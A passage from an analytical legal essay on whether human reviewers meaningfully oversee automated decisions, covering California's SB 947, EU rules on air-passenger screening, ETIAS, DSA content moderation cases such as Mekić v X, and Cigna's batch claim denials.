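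Legislators weakened the bill in other ways before they passed it. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they replaced "worker" with "employee", removed deactivations from the bill and deleted workers' own right to sue for damages. They also replaced workers' right to a copy of 12 months of data with a right to a description of it. The final act would probably do little for Uber's drivers in California, because state law generally allows platforms to treat drivers as independent contractors.

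The employer must tell an employee when it has relied primarily on a system. The employer must state in the notice that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and must name a contact. It does not have to state what the reviewer looked at, so it could use one standard sentence for every dismissal.

SB 947 best addresses the problem of evidence through its rule on the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the act. Such a rule would have helped Uber's drivers greatly in 2021. But it is carelessly drafted, beginning with "a disciplinary or deactivation decision" and then referring to "the disciplinary or termination decision". "Deactivation" looks like a remnant of the earlier text. An employer could argue that the rule does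 not cover dismissals, although the second phrase suggests that legislators meant it to.

The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. A union can waive the act's protections in a collective agreement, provided that the agreement contains protection from algorithmic management. Employees might also be able to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them seek some labour law penalties on the state's behalf.

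### The privacy regulator's three-part test

California also has privacy regulations on automated decisions, written by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Under the definition quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), human involvement requires a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

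The privacy test describes the reviewer better than SB 947, the labour act, does. SB 947 requires the employer to direct "a human" to corroborate the output but doesn't mention competence, and it lets that person veto only the use of the output. The privacy test covers both what the reviewer had the power to do and what she did in the particular case. But like the ICO's guidance, it sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't say how anyone outside the business would check compliance.

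As under Article 22, a business with sufficient human involvement avoids the compliance duties altogether, according to the National Law Review. Those duties include notifying people before using the system, letting them opt out in some circumstances and giving them access to information about how the business used it. The CPPA defended this boundary by arguing that decisions without human involvement are riskier.

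That is reasonable if the human involvement is real, but industry pressure also shaped the rule. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that businesses feared earlier drafts would cover spreadsheets and calculators, and that Newsom urged caution before the agency narrowed the definition.

SB 947 leaves these regulations in place for businesses subject to the state's privacy act. A single dismissal can therefore fall outside the privacy rules and still require a notice under the labour act. This happens when a competent manager carefully checks a score, which is enough human review under the privacy rules, but the employer still relies primarily on that score.

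### One dismissal in two places

Suppose a company runs warehouses in Leicester, England, and Fresno, California. At both, a program scores staff from 0 to 100 on the time between their scans and recommends dismissing anyone who stays below 40 for a month. Maya scores 31 because her scanner's failing battery made it record long gaps while she was working. An HR manager looks at her score and the scanner log for 40 seconds and confirms the dismissal. He has the authority to refuse, but nobody has told him that scanners fail. Suppose also that the dismissal takes place after July 2027 and that neither law has changed by then.

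Maya's dismissal in Leicester has a legal effect because it ends her contract. The manager acted in time and had authority, but he lacked the training to recognise the program's limitations and hardly assessed the case. By the ICO's criteria, the decision was probably solely automated. The company would answer that the ICO accepted an HR manager's review of clocking-in data, which appears very similar.

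If Maya is right, her dismissal is still not unlawful under Article 22C, but she can explain about the scanner and have a person look again. If the company is right, the article does not entitle her to either. She could still request her personal data and, if she has worked there long enough, claim unfair dismissal.

In Fresno, the company would say that it relied primarily on the program and that the manager corroborated the score with the log. SB 947 seems to allow this. Maya would receive the notice without asking for it and could request a description of her data, which might reveal the scanner's gaps. But the bill gives her no right to be heard or to have anyone reconsider the decision. If the Labor Commissioner took up her case, the company would have to prove it had complied, assuming the burden-of-proof rule covers dismissals.

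The two laws differ most sharply when the manager does nothing or does his job well.

| What the manager does | Leicester, under Articles 22A to 22D | Fresno, under SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the program sends the letter | Allowed with the four safeguards, if the program uses no sensitive data | Forbidden |
| Confirms the score after 40 seconds | Probably solely automated, so Maya has the four safeguards | Arguably allowed, with a notice and a description of her data |
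| Talks to Maya and checks other records, but still relies mainly on the score | Human decision, so none of the four safeguards | Allowed, with a notice and a description of her data |
| Discovers the faulty scanner | Can cancel the dismissal | Company must not use the score to dismiss her |

The British rules would protect Maya better after a careless review, if she could prove it was careless. The Californian notice is more useful when she cannot prove this, because the company must give it however careful the review was. A company determined to mislead her might still deny that it relied primarily on the program.

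Even the protection in the last row of the Californian column is limited, because most private employees in California work "at will", which means that an employer can dismiss them for any lawful reason. The company could not use the faulty score, but SB 947 would not stop it from dismissing her on other grounds.

### What is changing in the EU

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would move the EU a short way towards the British position. Its proposal for Article 22 lists the circumstances in which an organisation may take a solely automated decision, and makes clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Under the Working Party's stricter reading, a lender that could reasonably have used a loan officer might not be able to rely on the contract exception. The change would make it easier for lenders to automate decisions openly, so they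 would have less reason to keep a nominal reviewer, but applicants would also lose much of the protection that the present prohibition gives them.

Member states' governments appeared to drop the change in their early draft, but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, where the Commission's wording could return. For now the existing article applies.

The Omnibus package also includes changes to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and these moved faster. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026). *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports that the agreed text changes the timetable and some duties for high-risk systems, which include many programs for recruiting, monitoring and dismissing workers.

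Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limitations, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

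A company can comply with all this and still make solely automated decisions under the GDPR, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules intact. Article 14 of the AI Act is mostly about what the overseer is able to do, while under Article 22 of the GDPR it also matters what the reviewer did about the particular applicant. An overseer who monitors a recruitment program's error rates on a dashboard and can switch it off at any time may be doing excellent work under the AI Act, even though nobody has considered the individual candidates the program rejected.

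The two laws can still support each other. The training and controls that Article 14 calls for would make it easier for a reviewer to disagree with a score, and a court could use the system's instructions to establish what the reviewer should have known. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain harmful decisions based on a high-risk system's output. This right applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so a company cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer.

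The European Data Protection Board has chosen recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027, so regulators may soon have more evidence about what reviewers do in hiring. The participating national authorities will each examine recruitment in their own country and then compare findings. If they look at automated screening, they could ask employers for records of how many low-scoring applications a manager opened, how long each stayed open, and how many of those candidates got an interview. The ICO's case study suggests that these records would matter most.

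## Border police and passenger risk matches

Police units that screen air passengers count how many matches their software produces and how many remain after a person has checked them. These figures partly test one of the examples from which Wagner developed the idea of quasi-automation. Wagner argued that officers who receive a computer's suggestion to search a passenger may ignore it in theory but will follow it in practice. The figures show that reviewers discard a large share of matches before any officer sees them, but they reveal much less about the kind of match that leads to such a suggestion.

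### From a booking to a search

When someone books a flight, the airline keeps a passenger name record (PNR), which may include the itinerary, contact details, travel agent, payment method, seat and baggage. Passengers supply most of this information themselves, and the airline doesn't have to verify it. The EU's 2016 PNR Directive requires airlines to send these records to a national Passenger Information Unit. The records arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure, according to the European Commission's review of the directive, *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020).

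The unit's software compares each record with databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for, such as the Schengen Information System, which European police forces share. It also compares the record with "pre-determined criteria", patterns drawn from earlier investigations. One pattern might pick out passengers who paid cash for a last-minute ticket on a route popular with drug smugglers.

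A member of the unit's staff then reviews each match and either discards it or passes it to the police, customs or another authority. Officers at the airport may stop the passenger, search their luggage, arrest them or discreetly observe them.

In a database match, someone has usually already decided what should happen. If a court has issued an arrest warrant, the officer who arrests the passenger is carrying it out, and the software has only helped to find the person. A pattern match has no such decision behind it. Suppose a woman whose father has been taken to hospital pays cash for a last-minute ticket on the smugglers' route. Nobody suspected her until the software matched her booking. If the unit passes the match on and an officer searches her bag without considering anything else, the software has in effect chosen whom to search.

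### Why an officer might follow every match

Wagner's first reason is lack of time. A 2014 book about Frontex, the EU's border agency, gave 12 seconds as the average time a border guard has to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner thought it unlikely that guards would have much longer to assess a computer's result. But that figure describes ordinary border checks. The staff who review PNR matches usually have the data a day or more before the flight leaves. An officer at the gate may have less time, but a colleague should already have reviewed the match.

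Police use searches to test whether their patterns work. A search that finds nothing is still useful because it suggests that the pattern is too broad, so an officer who skipped matches that looked implausible would spoil the test. Wagner accepts that some officers can adjust the system, for instance by adding "ticket paid in cash" and seeing whether they catch more smugglers. That gives the police some control over future searches, but a passenger who matches because she paid in cash still gets searched.

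This incentive depends on someone collecting the results. The European Commission found that in some countries the authorities receiving matches gave the units little feedback, citing confidentiality and data protection. Many investigations were also still unfinished. Searches in those countries can't have done much to test the patterns.

Wagner also objected that officers are personally liable for mistakes, while no comparable rules apply to the software's developers. An officer could therefore take the blame for a search that the software had effectively determined. Liability might also affect the decision to search, since an officer might follow a weak match for fear of missing a smuggler or ignore it for fear of a complaint.

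The evidence for this is thin. Wagner's claim that officers would follow every lead rests partly on conversations with "individuals knowledgeable about the matter", and the claim about liability rests partly on conversations with people who ran PNR systems or negotiated PNR agreements. These people may well know how officers behave, but Wagner does not report how many matches officers followed or ignored.

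### What the Court of Justice requires of the review

Separate EU rules cover police work, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not govern these decisions. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive also restricts solely automated decisions, but Palmiotto (2024) notes in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that its transparency standards are lower than the GDPR's. Under the PNR Directive, staff must individually review every match "by non-automated means", and no authority may take a decision that seriously affects someone only because of the automated processing. The Commission's review counted further checks on arrival as an adverse effect, so on that view the ban covers a search at the airport.

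A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's version of the system, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the court upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly. It noted that individual review had found at least five in six of the people flagged by the software in 2018 and 2019 to be incorrect matches. The system's suitability for its purpose therefore depended essentially on the people who checked its results.

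The judgment describes the reviewer's task in more detail than the Article 29 Working Party's guidance on Article 22 does. Each unit needs clear and objective criteria for its reviewers. They must check whether the person may be involved in terrorism or serious crime and whether the match is discriminatory. The unit may not pass on a match unless the review finds something that supports a reasonable suspicion. It must also document the processing, including the human review, so that others can check whether it was lawful. When the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's result.

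The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of those criteria, without human intervention or review. They reasoned that the directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined", and that such software could make the review pointless, since a reviewer who cannot find out why the program flagged someone has little to check. It is less clear whether a unit could train a model once, have people approve it and then leave it unchanged. Its criteria might count as pre-determined, but the objection about review would still apply if nobody could explain the model.

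Wagner describes a system in which police add social media data bought from private companies to passenger records. Buying such data to look for suspects would be very hard to reconcile with the ruling, in which the CJEU allowed comparisons only with databases of people or objects sought or under alert, and required competent authorities to run the national databases.

But the required review may not help the woman who paid cash for her ticket. The judges said that the patterns must take account of both incriminating and exonerating circumstances, yet her booking doesn't mention the hospital. Unlike Austria's job-seekers, she may get no chance to explain herself until an officer stops her. Even then, the judgment does not expressly require the officer to reconsider the match after hearing her.

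The passenger could go to court after the search. The authorities must make sure that she can understand how the criteria and the program work, though they need not reveal the criteria themselves during the administrative procedure. The court must be able to examine the criteria, and so must she, unless state security is at stake. To challenge the search, she first has to know that a match led to it. According to an article on Verfassungsblog (2023), the judgment seems to imply a duty to notify people after a verified match, which neither the directive nor most national laws expressly contained. The article also notes that the judges never said how many false matches would make a system disproportionate.

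### How many matches survive the review

The Commission published percentages for the EU as a whole. The German government (Bundesregierung) has published more detailed and more recent numbers in two answers to members of parliament, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

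| | Flagged by software | Passed on after review | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% of passengers | About 84% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% of passengers | About 81% |
| Germany, 2024 | 214,240 cases | 89,982 cases | 58% |
| Germany, 2025 | 247,042 cases | 100,406 cases | 59% |

The reviewers discarded some matches, so they were not rubber-stamping matches in general. Uber could not produce this kind of evidence about its fraud team. The German government also states that staff review every match that reaches the unit.

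The workload also looks manageable. The German unit had 100 posts in June 2026, all filled. If everyone did nothing but review matches for 220 days a year, each would handle about 11 cases a day. The staff also answer thousands of requests from investigators, so the reviewers must handle more. But even if only a quarter of the staff reviewed matches, each would have about ten minutes per case, far more than 12 seconds.

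The share of discarded matches is a weaker measure of how good the review is. Many false matches arise because a passenger shares a name with a wanted person and the airline booking often lacks a date of birth. One country told the Commission that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because it could not confirm the passengers' identities. Some of those passengers may have been the people the police wanted. The judges' "five in six" therefore probably includes matches that nobody could verify as well as those that were wrong. The Commission also warned that countries did not compile their statistics uniformly, so the lower German share does not show that German reviewers are less careful.

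A more serious limitation is that nearly all the German matches came from databases. Patterns produced 4,615 of the 247,042 cases in 2025, or just under 2 per cent. The government did not say how many of these the reviewers passed on, so they could have approved every one without reading it and the published total would look the same. Reviewers who are good at telling a passenger from a wanted man with the same name may also be bad at judging whether a cash payment is suspicious.

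In 2025 German police and customs recorded 12,819 measures after finding a passenger who was the person named in an alert, including 1,556 arrests, 5,408 targeted checks and 458 refusals of entry. These figures leave out searches that followed a pattern match and cases where an officer considered a match and let the passenger go, so Wagner's prediction about those officers remains untested.

This would be easy to test. The unit could publish the discard rate for each pattern, and the police could record how often officers decided against a search and how often a search found something. If reviewers almost never reject a pattern's matches, and the resulting searches almost never find anything, that would be a strong sign of quasi-automation.

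### The patterns and the caseload today

On 13 October 2025 Germany was using 83 patterns. The federal police had requested 53, customs 27 and the federal criminal police three. Only 17 had been in use for more than a year, although the oldest dated from December 2021. This turnover suggests that people revise the patterns, as the judgment requires, but the government did not explain why it had dropped the earlier ones.

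The caseload is growing faster than the staff. Cases rose by 15 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while the unit grew from 93 posts in October 2025 to 100 in June 2026. The members of parliament who asked for the figures noted that, after the judgment, Germany had limited the screening of flights within the EU to selected routes. By the end of 2025, Germany had selected every such route into the country and 235 routes out of it.

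New EU rules will add passport data from the boarding process to the booking data, but the central router for sending them was not yet operating in June 2026. The Commission expects the dates of birth in the passport data to prevent many false matches. Reviewers will then probably discard a smaller share of matches, even if they are as careful as before.

### ETIAS: only a person may refuse

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will divide the work similarly for people who can visit most of Europe without a visa, such as Americans and Britons. They will have to apply online before they travel. Under Regulation 2018/1240, software compares each application with police and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. These indicators can combine details such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation. If the software finds no match,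 the system grants the authorisation automatically.

If there is a match, staff at the ETIAS Central Unit, which is part of Frontex, check whether it concerns the applicant. If they confirm it or remain in doubt, the application goes to officials in one of the participating countries, who decide whether to grant it. The regulation forbids those officials to decide automatically on the basis of a risk indicator and requires them to assess each applicant individually. The officials have less freedom with some database matches. For example, they must refuse the application if the applicant's passport is listed as stolen.

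This arrangement automates only the favourable decisions, so a person must sign every refusal. But the software still determines who is at risk of one. If two applicants have equally weak reasons for travelling, only the one who matches an indicator will have to satisfy an official. The British Home Office used a tool with a comparable effect between 2015 and 2020. As Palmiotto describes, it sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials examined the higher-risk applications more closely. The Home Office argued that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. It agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court could consider that argument.

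An ETIAS official could also rubber-stamp a match by treating the indicator as sufficient grounds for refusal and adding a standard explanation. Applicants have a right to reasons and to an appeal, which should expose some of these cases. The EU scheduled the launch for the last quarter of 2026, followed by a transitional period of at least six months, so nobody will be able to measure how often officials refuse flagged applicants for some time.

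## Content moderation and the EU Digital Services Act

Content moderators decide whether posts that users or software have flagged may stay online. Wagner gave Facebook's moderators as another example of quasi-automation, because they had only a few seconds for each post. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted later, in 2022, lets platforms automate moderation but requires them to disclose it and to involve qualified staff when a user complains.

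### From a flag to a moderator's click

If someone posts a photograph of a bombing victim with a caption condemning the attack, software may flag the picture as violent, or other users may report it. In Wagner's 2019 account of Facebook, a moderator did not necessarily see such a post. An algorithm first ranked flagged posts based on how many users had complained and what about, how urgent Facebook thought the complaint was, whether the media were reporting on the case, and whether the complaint came from a privileged source such as a judge or police officer. Anecdotal reports suggested that dozens of users had to complain before a moderator saw a post, except in very urgent cases such as self-harm or child sexual abuse.

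A post that ranked high enough went to a moderator, who often worked for a low-paying contractor and had no legal training. Some moderators in the Philippines handled thousands of cases a day. A moderator who handled 3,000 cases in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten seconds for each.

Another algorithm then checked the moderators' answers for validity and consistency. Such a check can catch careless work, but it can also discourage good judgment. If most moderators would mark the photograph as violent, one who reads the caption and leaves the post up may look inconsistent even if that decision is right.

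### Sorting data or making decisions?

Wagner concluded that these moderators were doing "multiple rounds of coding of a large data set", which is very different from deciding what appears on Facebook. Coding here means sorting items into categories, as a researcher does with survey answers. Facebook wrote the categories, one algorithm chose the items, and another checked the sorting. Wagner suggested that Facebook kept people involved partly to give the impression of human control.

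This describes the job well, but it does not show that moderators rubber-stamp flags. A moderator who leaves the photograph up has overruled the flag. Judges also apply other people's rules to cases that other people bring, and a few seconds may be plenty for an obvious advertisement for fake watches. Wagner gives no figures for how often moderators reject flags in difficult cases, which would help. The suggestion about Facebook's motives is also speculative, since Wagner accepts that moderators did some work software could not yet do.

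In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman reported that major platforms were increasingly using AI for moderation that had previously needed a person. They put Facebook's moderation workforce at 15,000 people worldwide. The volume of content helps to explain the shift to AI. In three months, YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments.

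Griffin and Stallman described the vast majority of moderation decisions as fully automated. Platforms report a lower share in the EU. In September 2026, the European Commission counted 3.8 billion restrictions over six months, of which platforms had labelled 43 per cent as fully automated. The figures cover different periods and services, and platforms disagree about what "fully automated" means.

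More automation may also change which posts reach a person. If software removes the fake watches by itself, a larger share of the posts moderators see will be like the bombing photograph, and a few seconds are less likely to be enough to judge those.

### What platforms have to disclose

Article 17 of the DSA applies to hosting services, which store content for their users. When such a service restricts a post or an account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. Restrictions include removals, suspensions, cuts in payments and less obvious measures such as showing a post to fewer people. The statement must set out the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke and the ways to challenge the decision. Where applicable, it must also disclose whether the service used automated means to find the content or to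 decide what to do about it.

Under Article 15, services must report publicly on their automated tools, including possible error rates and safeguards. Online platforms must also report how many complaints they received and how often they reversed a decision. The largest platforms must publish the size and qualifications of their moderation staff.

The consultation version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) confirms that the duty to give reasons applies whether or not the decision was automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. A platform therefore cannot avoid explaining a restriction by having someone confirm it, in the way that Uber avoided explaining the fourth driver's deactivation by interviewing him. But the DSA does not prohibit automated restrictions, so software can remove the photograph without anyone looking at it, provided that the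 platform discloses this.

### The GDPR's limit on the same decision

The GDPR can prohibit automated content removal that the DSA only requires a platform to disclose. The EDPB thought removing someone's content could affect them significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. It would treat the removal as solely automated if no human is involved, if the human's involvement is not meaningful, or if the human "draws strongly" on the software's recommendation.

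The last condition comes from the SCHUFA judgment, where a bank relied on another company's score. The EDPB applied it to moderators who rely on their own employer's software, much as Austria's Supreme Administrative Court had applied it to job advisers. Read literally, the condition could cover a moderator who studies the photograph for five minutes and then gives great weight to a classifier she knows is reliable. It makes more sense if it covers only cases where the recommendation settles the result.

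A platform can still automate such a decision if one of the exceptions applies. The EDPB treated the DSA's rules for reporting illegal content as a law that authorises automated decisions and provides safeguards. For illegal content that platforms find through their own scans, it told them to check whether an exception applies. A platform might therefore need different legal grounds for removing two identical photographs if a user reported one and software found the other. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as political opinions, which many contested posts reveal. The EDPB adopted the final guidelines on 17 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

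The Ghent Court of Appeal in Belgium had already applied Article 22 to Meta on 3 June 2024. Meta had deleted some of a politician's Facebook posts and reduced the reach of his page (Stolle, 2024, *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*). Restricting someone's reach without telling them is commonly called shadowbanning. Meta could demonstrate human intervention for only one of the sanctions. As in the Uber appeal, the company lost because it lacked evidence of what its own staff had done.

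The judges held that only the shadowban affected the politician significantly, because it limited his ability to spread political messages. They considered whether the exception for contracts applied, since Meta has to enforce its terms to keep users safe. But no human had intervened in the shadowban and the politician had no way to contest it, so Meta had not provided the necessary safeguards. He received €27,279 in damages.

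One of the deleted posts showed the victim of a terrorist attack, much like the bombing photograph. The judges found that Meta had wrongly removed it, because Meta's rules did not prohibit such pictures in posts that condemned the violence. Yet the deletion did not count as a significant effect under Article 22. That may be reasonable for a single post, but it means the article offers little protection against the most common mistakes by moderators and their software.

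### Fully, partially or not automated

Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons to the DSA Transparency Database, which the Commission runs and anyone can search. In separate fields of each entry, the platform states whether it found the content by automated means and whether its decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated.

According to the Commission's documentation, a decision is fully automated if the "entire decision-process was carried out without human intervention". *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compares all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. The paper found no definition of the "decision-process" and attributes the platforms' differing use of the automation labels mainly to this.

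The clearest example was Meta, which declared heavy use of fully automated decisions on Facebook and Instagram in its transparency reports but submitted none to the database, where it labelled most decisions as partially automated. Meta may have counted people who trained the software or wrote its rules as part of the process. It may also have avoided the label "fully automated" because a user could cite it as evidence in a claim under Article 22. The study does not show which explanation is correct. It found the most inconsistencies in the data from X, formerly Twitter.

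*Automated Transparency* (2024), which examines 131 million statements from November 2023, also criticises the database for leaving platforms too much discretion. Both studies cover the database's first few months. The Commission has since run checks on the data and planned to adapt the database's fields to the transparency reports in July 2025, according to slides from FOSDEM, a software conference. Meta's early labels are therefore poor evidence of how it labels decisions now.

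"Fully automated" is the most informative label because a platform has little reason to claim it falsely. "Partially automated" could describe a moderator who watched a whole video after software flagged it, one who confirmed the flag in three seconds, or one who removed a single copy of an image before software deleted 10,000 others. "Not automated" means only that a person made the decision, possibly without reading the post's caption.

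The totals do not show how closely people reviewed each restriction either, because the database has no field for the time a moderator spent. If 57 per cent of the 3.8 billion restrictions involved a person, people took part in about 12 million a day. Spending five seconds on each would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts, which platforms could manage fairly easily. Spending a minute on each would take about 25,000. The overall percentages are also a poor guide to social media, because Google Shopping submits most of the statements, largely about product listings.

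The most serious gap is that platforms submit statements only when they restrict something. If a moderator rejects a flag and leaves the photograph up, the database does not record the decision. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often moderators disagree with the software, although they can do so for the German unit that checks air passengers. The reversals in the transparency reports are a partial substitute, but they cover only decisions that users contested.

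A reader can learn more from an individual statement, because platforms must describe the facts they relied on in their own words and could mention what a moderator considered. But the public version must omit personal data, and outsiders usually cannot compare it with the post or the message the user received. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) also assesses only the public versions of 25 real statements, each from a different platform.

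### Mekić v X: one restriction under two laws

On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher with about 20,000 followers on X, shared criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. His post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software flagged the post and restricted his whole account. X stopped suggesting his account in searches, and people who did not follow him no longer saw his posts in their timelines.

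Mekić learned of this from other users. Five days after the post, X reviewed the restriction again, decided it was a mistake and lifted it, but did not tell him that either. He asked X for his data and an explanation, received mostly general descriptions of its policies, and brought two cases in Amsterdam without a lawyer.

The Amsterdam District Court ruled on Mekić's GDPR claim against X on 4 July 2024 (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). X argued that the restriction on his account was not an automated decision because people had set the software's parameters. The judge rejected this because nobody had intervened in the decision about Mekić's account. Human intervention would require someone with the authority to change the restriction to review it and consider all the relevant data. By X's reasoning, almost no decision would count as solely automated, since people set the parameters of nearly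 all software.

The judge also found that the restriction could affect Mekić significantly, because he used the account to promote himself professionally and losing reach affected his work. The judge added that if X reported him to NCMEC, an American organisation that combats child abuse, he might be refused entry to the United States. This second reason is weaker, because the judge found too little evidence that X had made such a report.

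The judge found that X had done nothing wrong by restricting the account while it investigated, but that it should have told Mekić at once and explained the automated decision when he asked. Mekić had asked only for information, so the case did not test Article 22's prohibition itself, and the judge did not examine whether one of the article's exceptions allowed X to automate the decision. X had a month to tell him which factors the software had considered and to supply other data, and would have to pay €4,000 a day if it missed the deadline.

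The DSA claim went to a subdistrict judge at the same Court of Amsterdam (2024), who ruled the next day. X argued that Article 17 did not apply because it had restricted an account, not specific posts. The judge rejected this because hiding the account also hid the posts. The judge also found that none of X's messages was an adequate statement of reasons. The first was an automatic acknowledgement, the second described X's policy in general terms, and the third identified the post but did not explain how Mekić could challenge the restriction. The number of posts X handles was no excuse, the judge held, because the DSA places additional duties on large platforms.

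Mekić won $1.87, the part of his subscription fee that he had claimed. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, believed this was the first award of damages under the DSA. He warned that other users may struggle to prove a shadowban. Anyone can check whether an account appears in a search, but a user whose posts rank lower in other people's timelines may never be sure that the platform did anything.

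X accepted that software had imposed the restriction, so neither judge had to assess a moderator's work. If a moderator had confirmed the flag after three seconds, Mekić's DSA claim would have been just as strong, because he was entitled to reasons either way. His GDPR claim would have been harder, since he would first have had to show that the moderator's involvement was not meaningful. But the GDPR claim gave him access to much more information.

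Part of that information came from Guano, X's internal system for recording every action on an account in chronological order. X released its notes on Mekić but blacked out large parts as trade secrets. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and largely ruled against X on 14 April 2026 (ICTRecht, *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog*, 2026). The court required X to show concretely how disclosing each kind of information would cause harm, and X mostly failed to do so.

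A log like this could help a user find out whether a person decided, because it may show when the software flagged a post and when a moderator acted. But the judges let X withhold its employees' names and give only the day of an automated action, since the exact time could help bots evade its systems. The user may therefore be unable to tell whether a moderator confirmed the software's flag after three seconds or after reviewing the post all afternoon.

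Mekić had also asked the ACM, the Dutch consumer and market regulator, to act against X, but it refused in March 2025. Two members of parliament complained that his pending lawsuit was one of the reasons. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, Van Bruggen (2026) replied for the government that the ACM may take a pending civil case into account when it sets priorities. A user who goes to court may therefore have to do without a regulator's power to investigate.

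### Does every complaint need a person?

Article 20 gives users a right to complain to an online platform about its moderation decisions. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Under Article 20(6), suitably qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and platforms may not take those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". This rule covers only complaints, so a platform may still use software alone to remove a post in the first place.

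Griffin and Stallman argue that the DSA does not require a person to look at every complaint. Staff can supervise a system without examining each case, and Recital 58 requires complaint-handling "systems" to be subject to human review, without mentioning individual complaints. They would prefer to have fewer, well-paid experts examine representative samples and correct the software's systematic errors. They think people who lose an entire account should generally still be able to appeal to a person and discuss the decision.

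The recital supports this reading, but the article is harder to reconcile with it. If software rejects a complaint that nobody sees, that decision rests solely on automated means, even if an expert examines a sample of other complaints the following week. The British regulator took this view of spot checks in its draft guidance on automated decisions. Recitals can help interpret an article but cannot override it, so the stricter reading seems more natural.

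Griffin and Stallman's practical objection is stronger. Moderators already work to demanding quotas and tend to defer to software, so giving them every complaint could produce more rubber-stamping. The DSA hardly regulates their pay, training or working conditions. Hiring more people would help, and the number needed depends on how many users complain. If users contested 1% of the comments YouTube removed in those three months, and each complaint took two minutes to review, YouTube would need about 540 people on duty each day. That would be expensive but possible for a company of its size. If users contested 10%, it would need about 5,400.

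Sampling and individual review also solve different problems. An expert who notices in a sample of complaints that the software keeps removing news photographs can prevent thousands of future mistakes, but that does not restore the photograph of someone whose complaint was not in the sample. Reviewing every complaint could restore it, if the moderator has time to read the caption. Article 20 requires platforms to handle complaints diligently, but it sets no minimum time for reviewing each one.

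## Insurance doctors who sign denials in batches

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care that they do not consider "medically necessary". In many states, only a doctor or another qualified clinician may make that judgment, so an insurer can't lawfully refuse on medical grounds without one. A reviewer's signature has a different legal effect in Europe, where it can take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

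### Why a doctor has to decide

A clerk or a program can reject some claims without medical knowledge, such as a claim for cosmetic surgery that the policy excludes, or one where the hospital entered a code that does not exist. But medical necessity depends on the patient's condition, and an insurer that denies it is contradicting the doctor who ordered the care. Section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code therefore lets only a licensed physician, or a licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", refuse care as medically unnecessary.

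Insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to review claims. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect these doctors to examine patients' records, consult coverage policies and use their expertise (*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, 2023).

The requirement also makes refusals expensive. A nurse usually screens the claim before a medical director reviews it, and former insurance executives said that processing a denial can cost a few hundred dollars. If a test costs about that much, the insurer saves money by paying for it without reviewing the claim. So the rule could protect patients even when no doctor read their claims.

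### How PxDx works

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, found a cheaper way to deny claims. More than a decade ago, a team led by Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, listed tests and procedures with the diagnoses that Cigna thought justified each one. Cigna called the list PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the codes on each claim with the list. Cigna can pay automatically if they match, and sends the claim to a medical director for denial if they don't.

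Former employees said the medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening any patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds. Muney himself said no doctor or nurse reviewed them.

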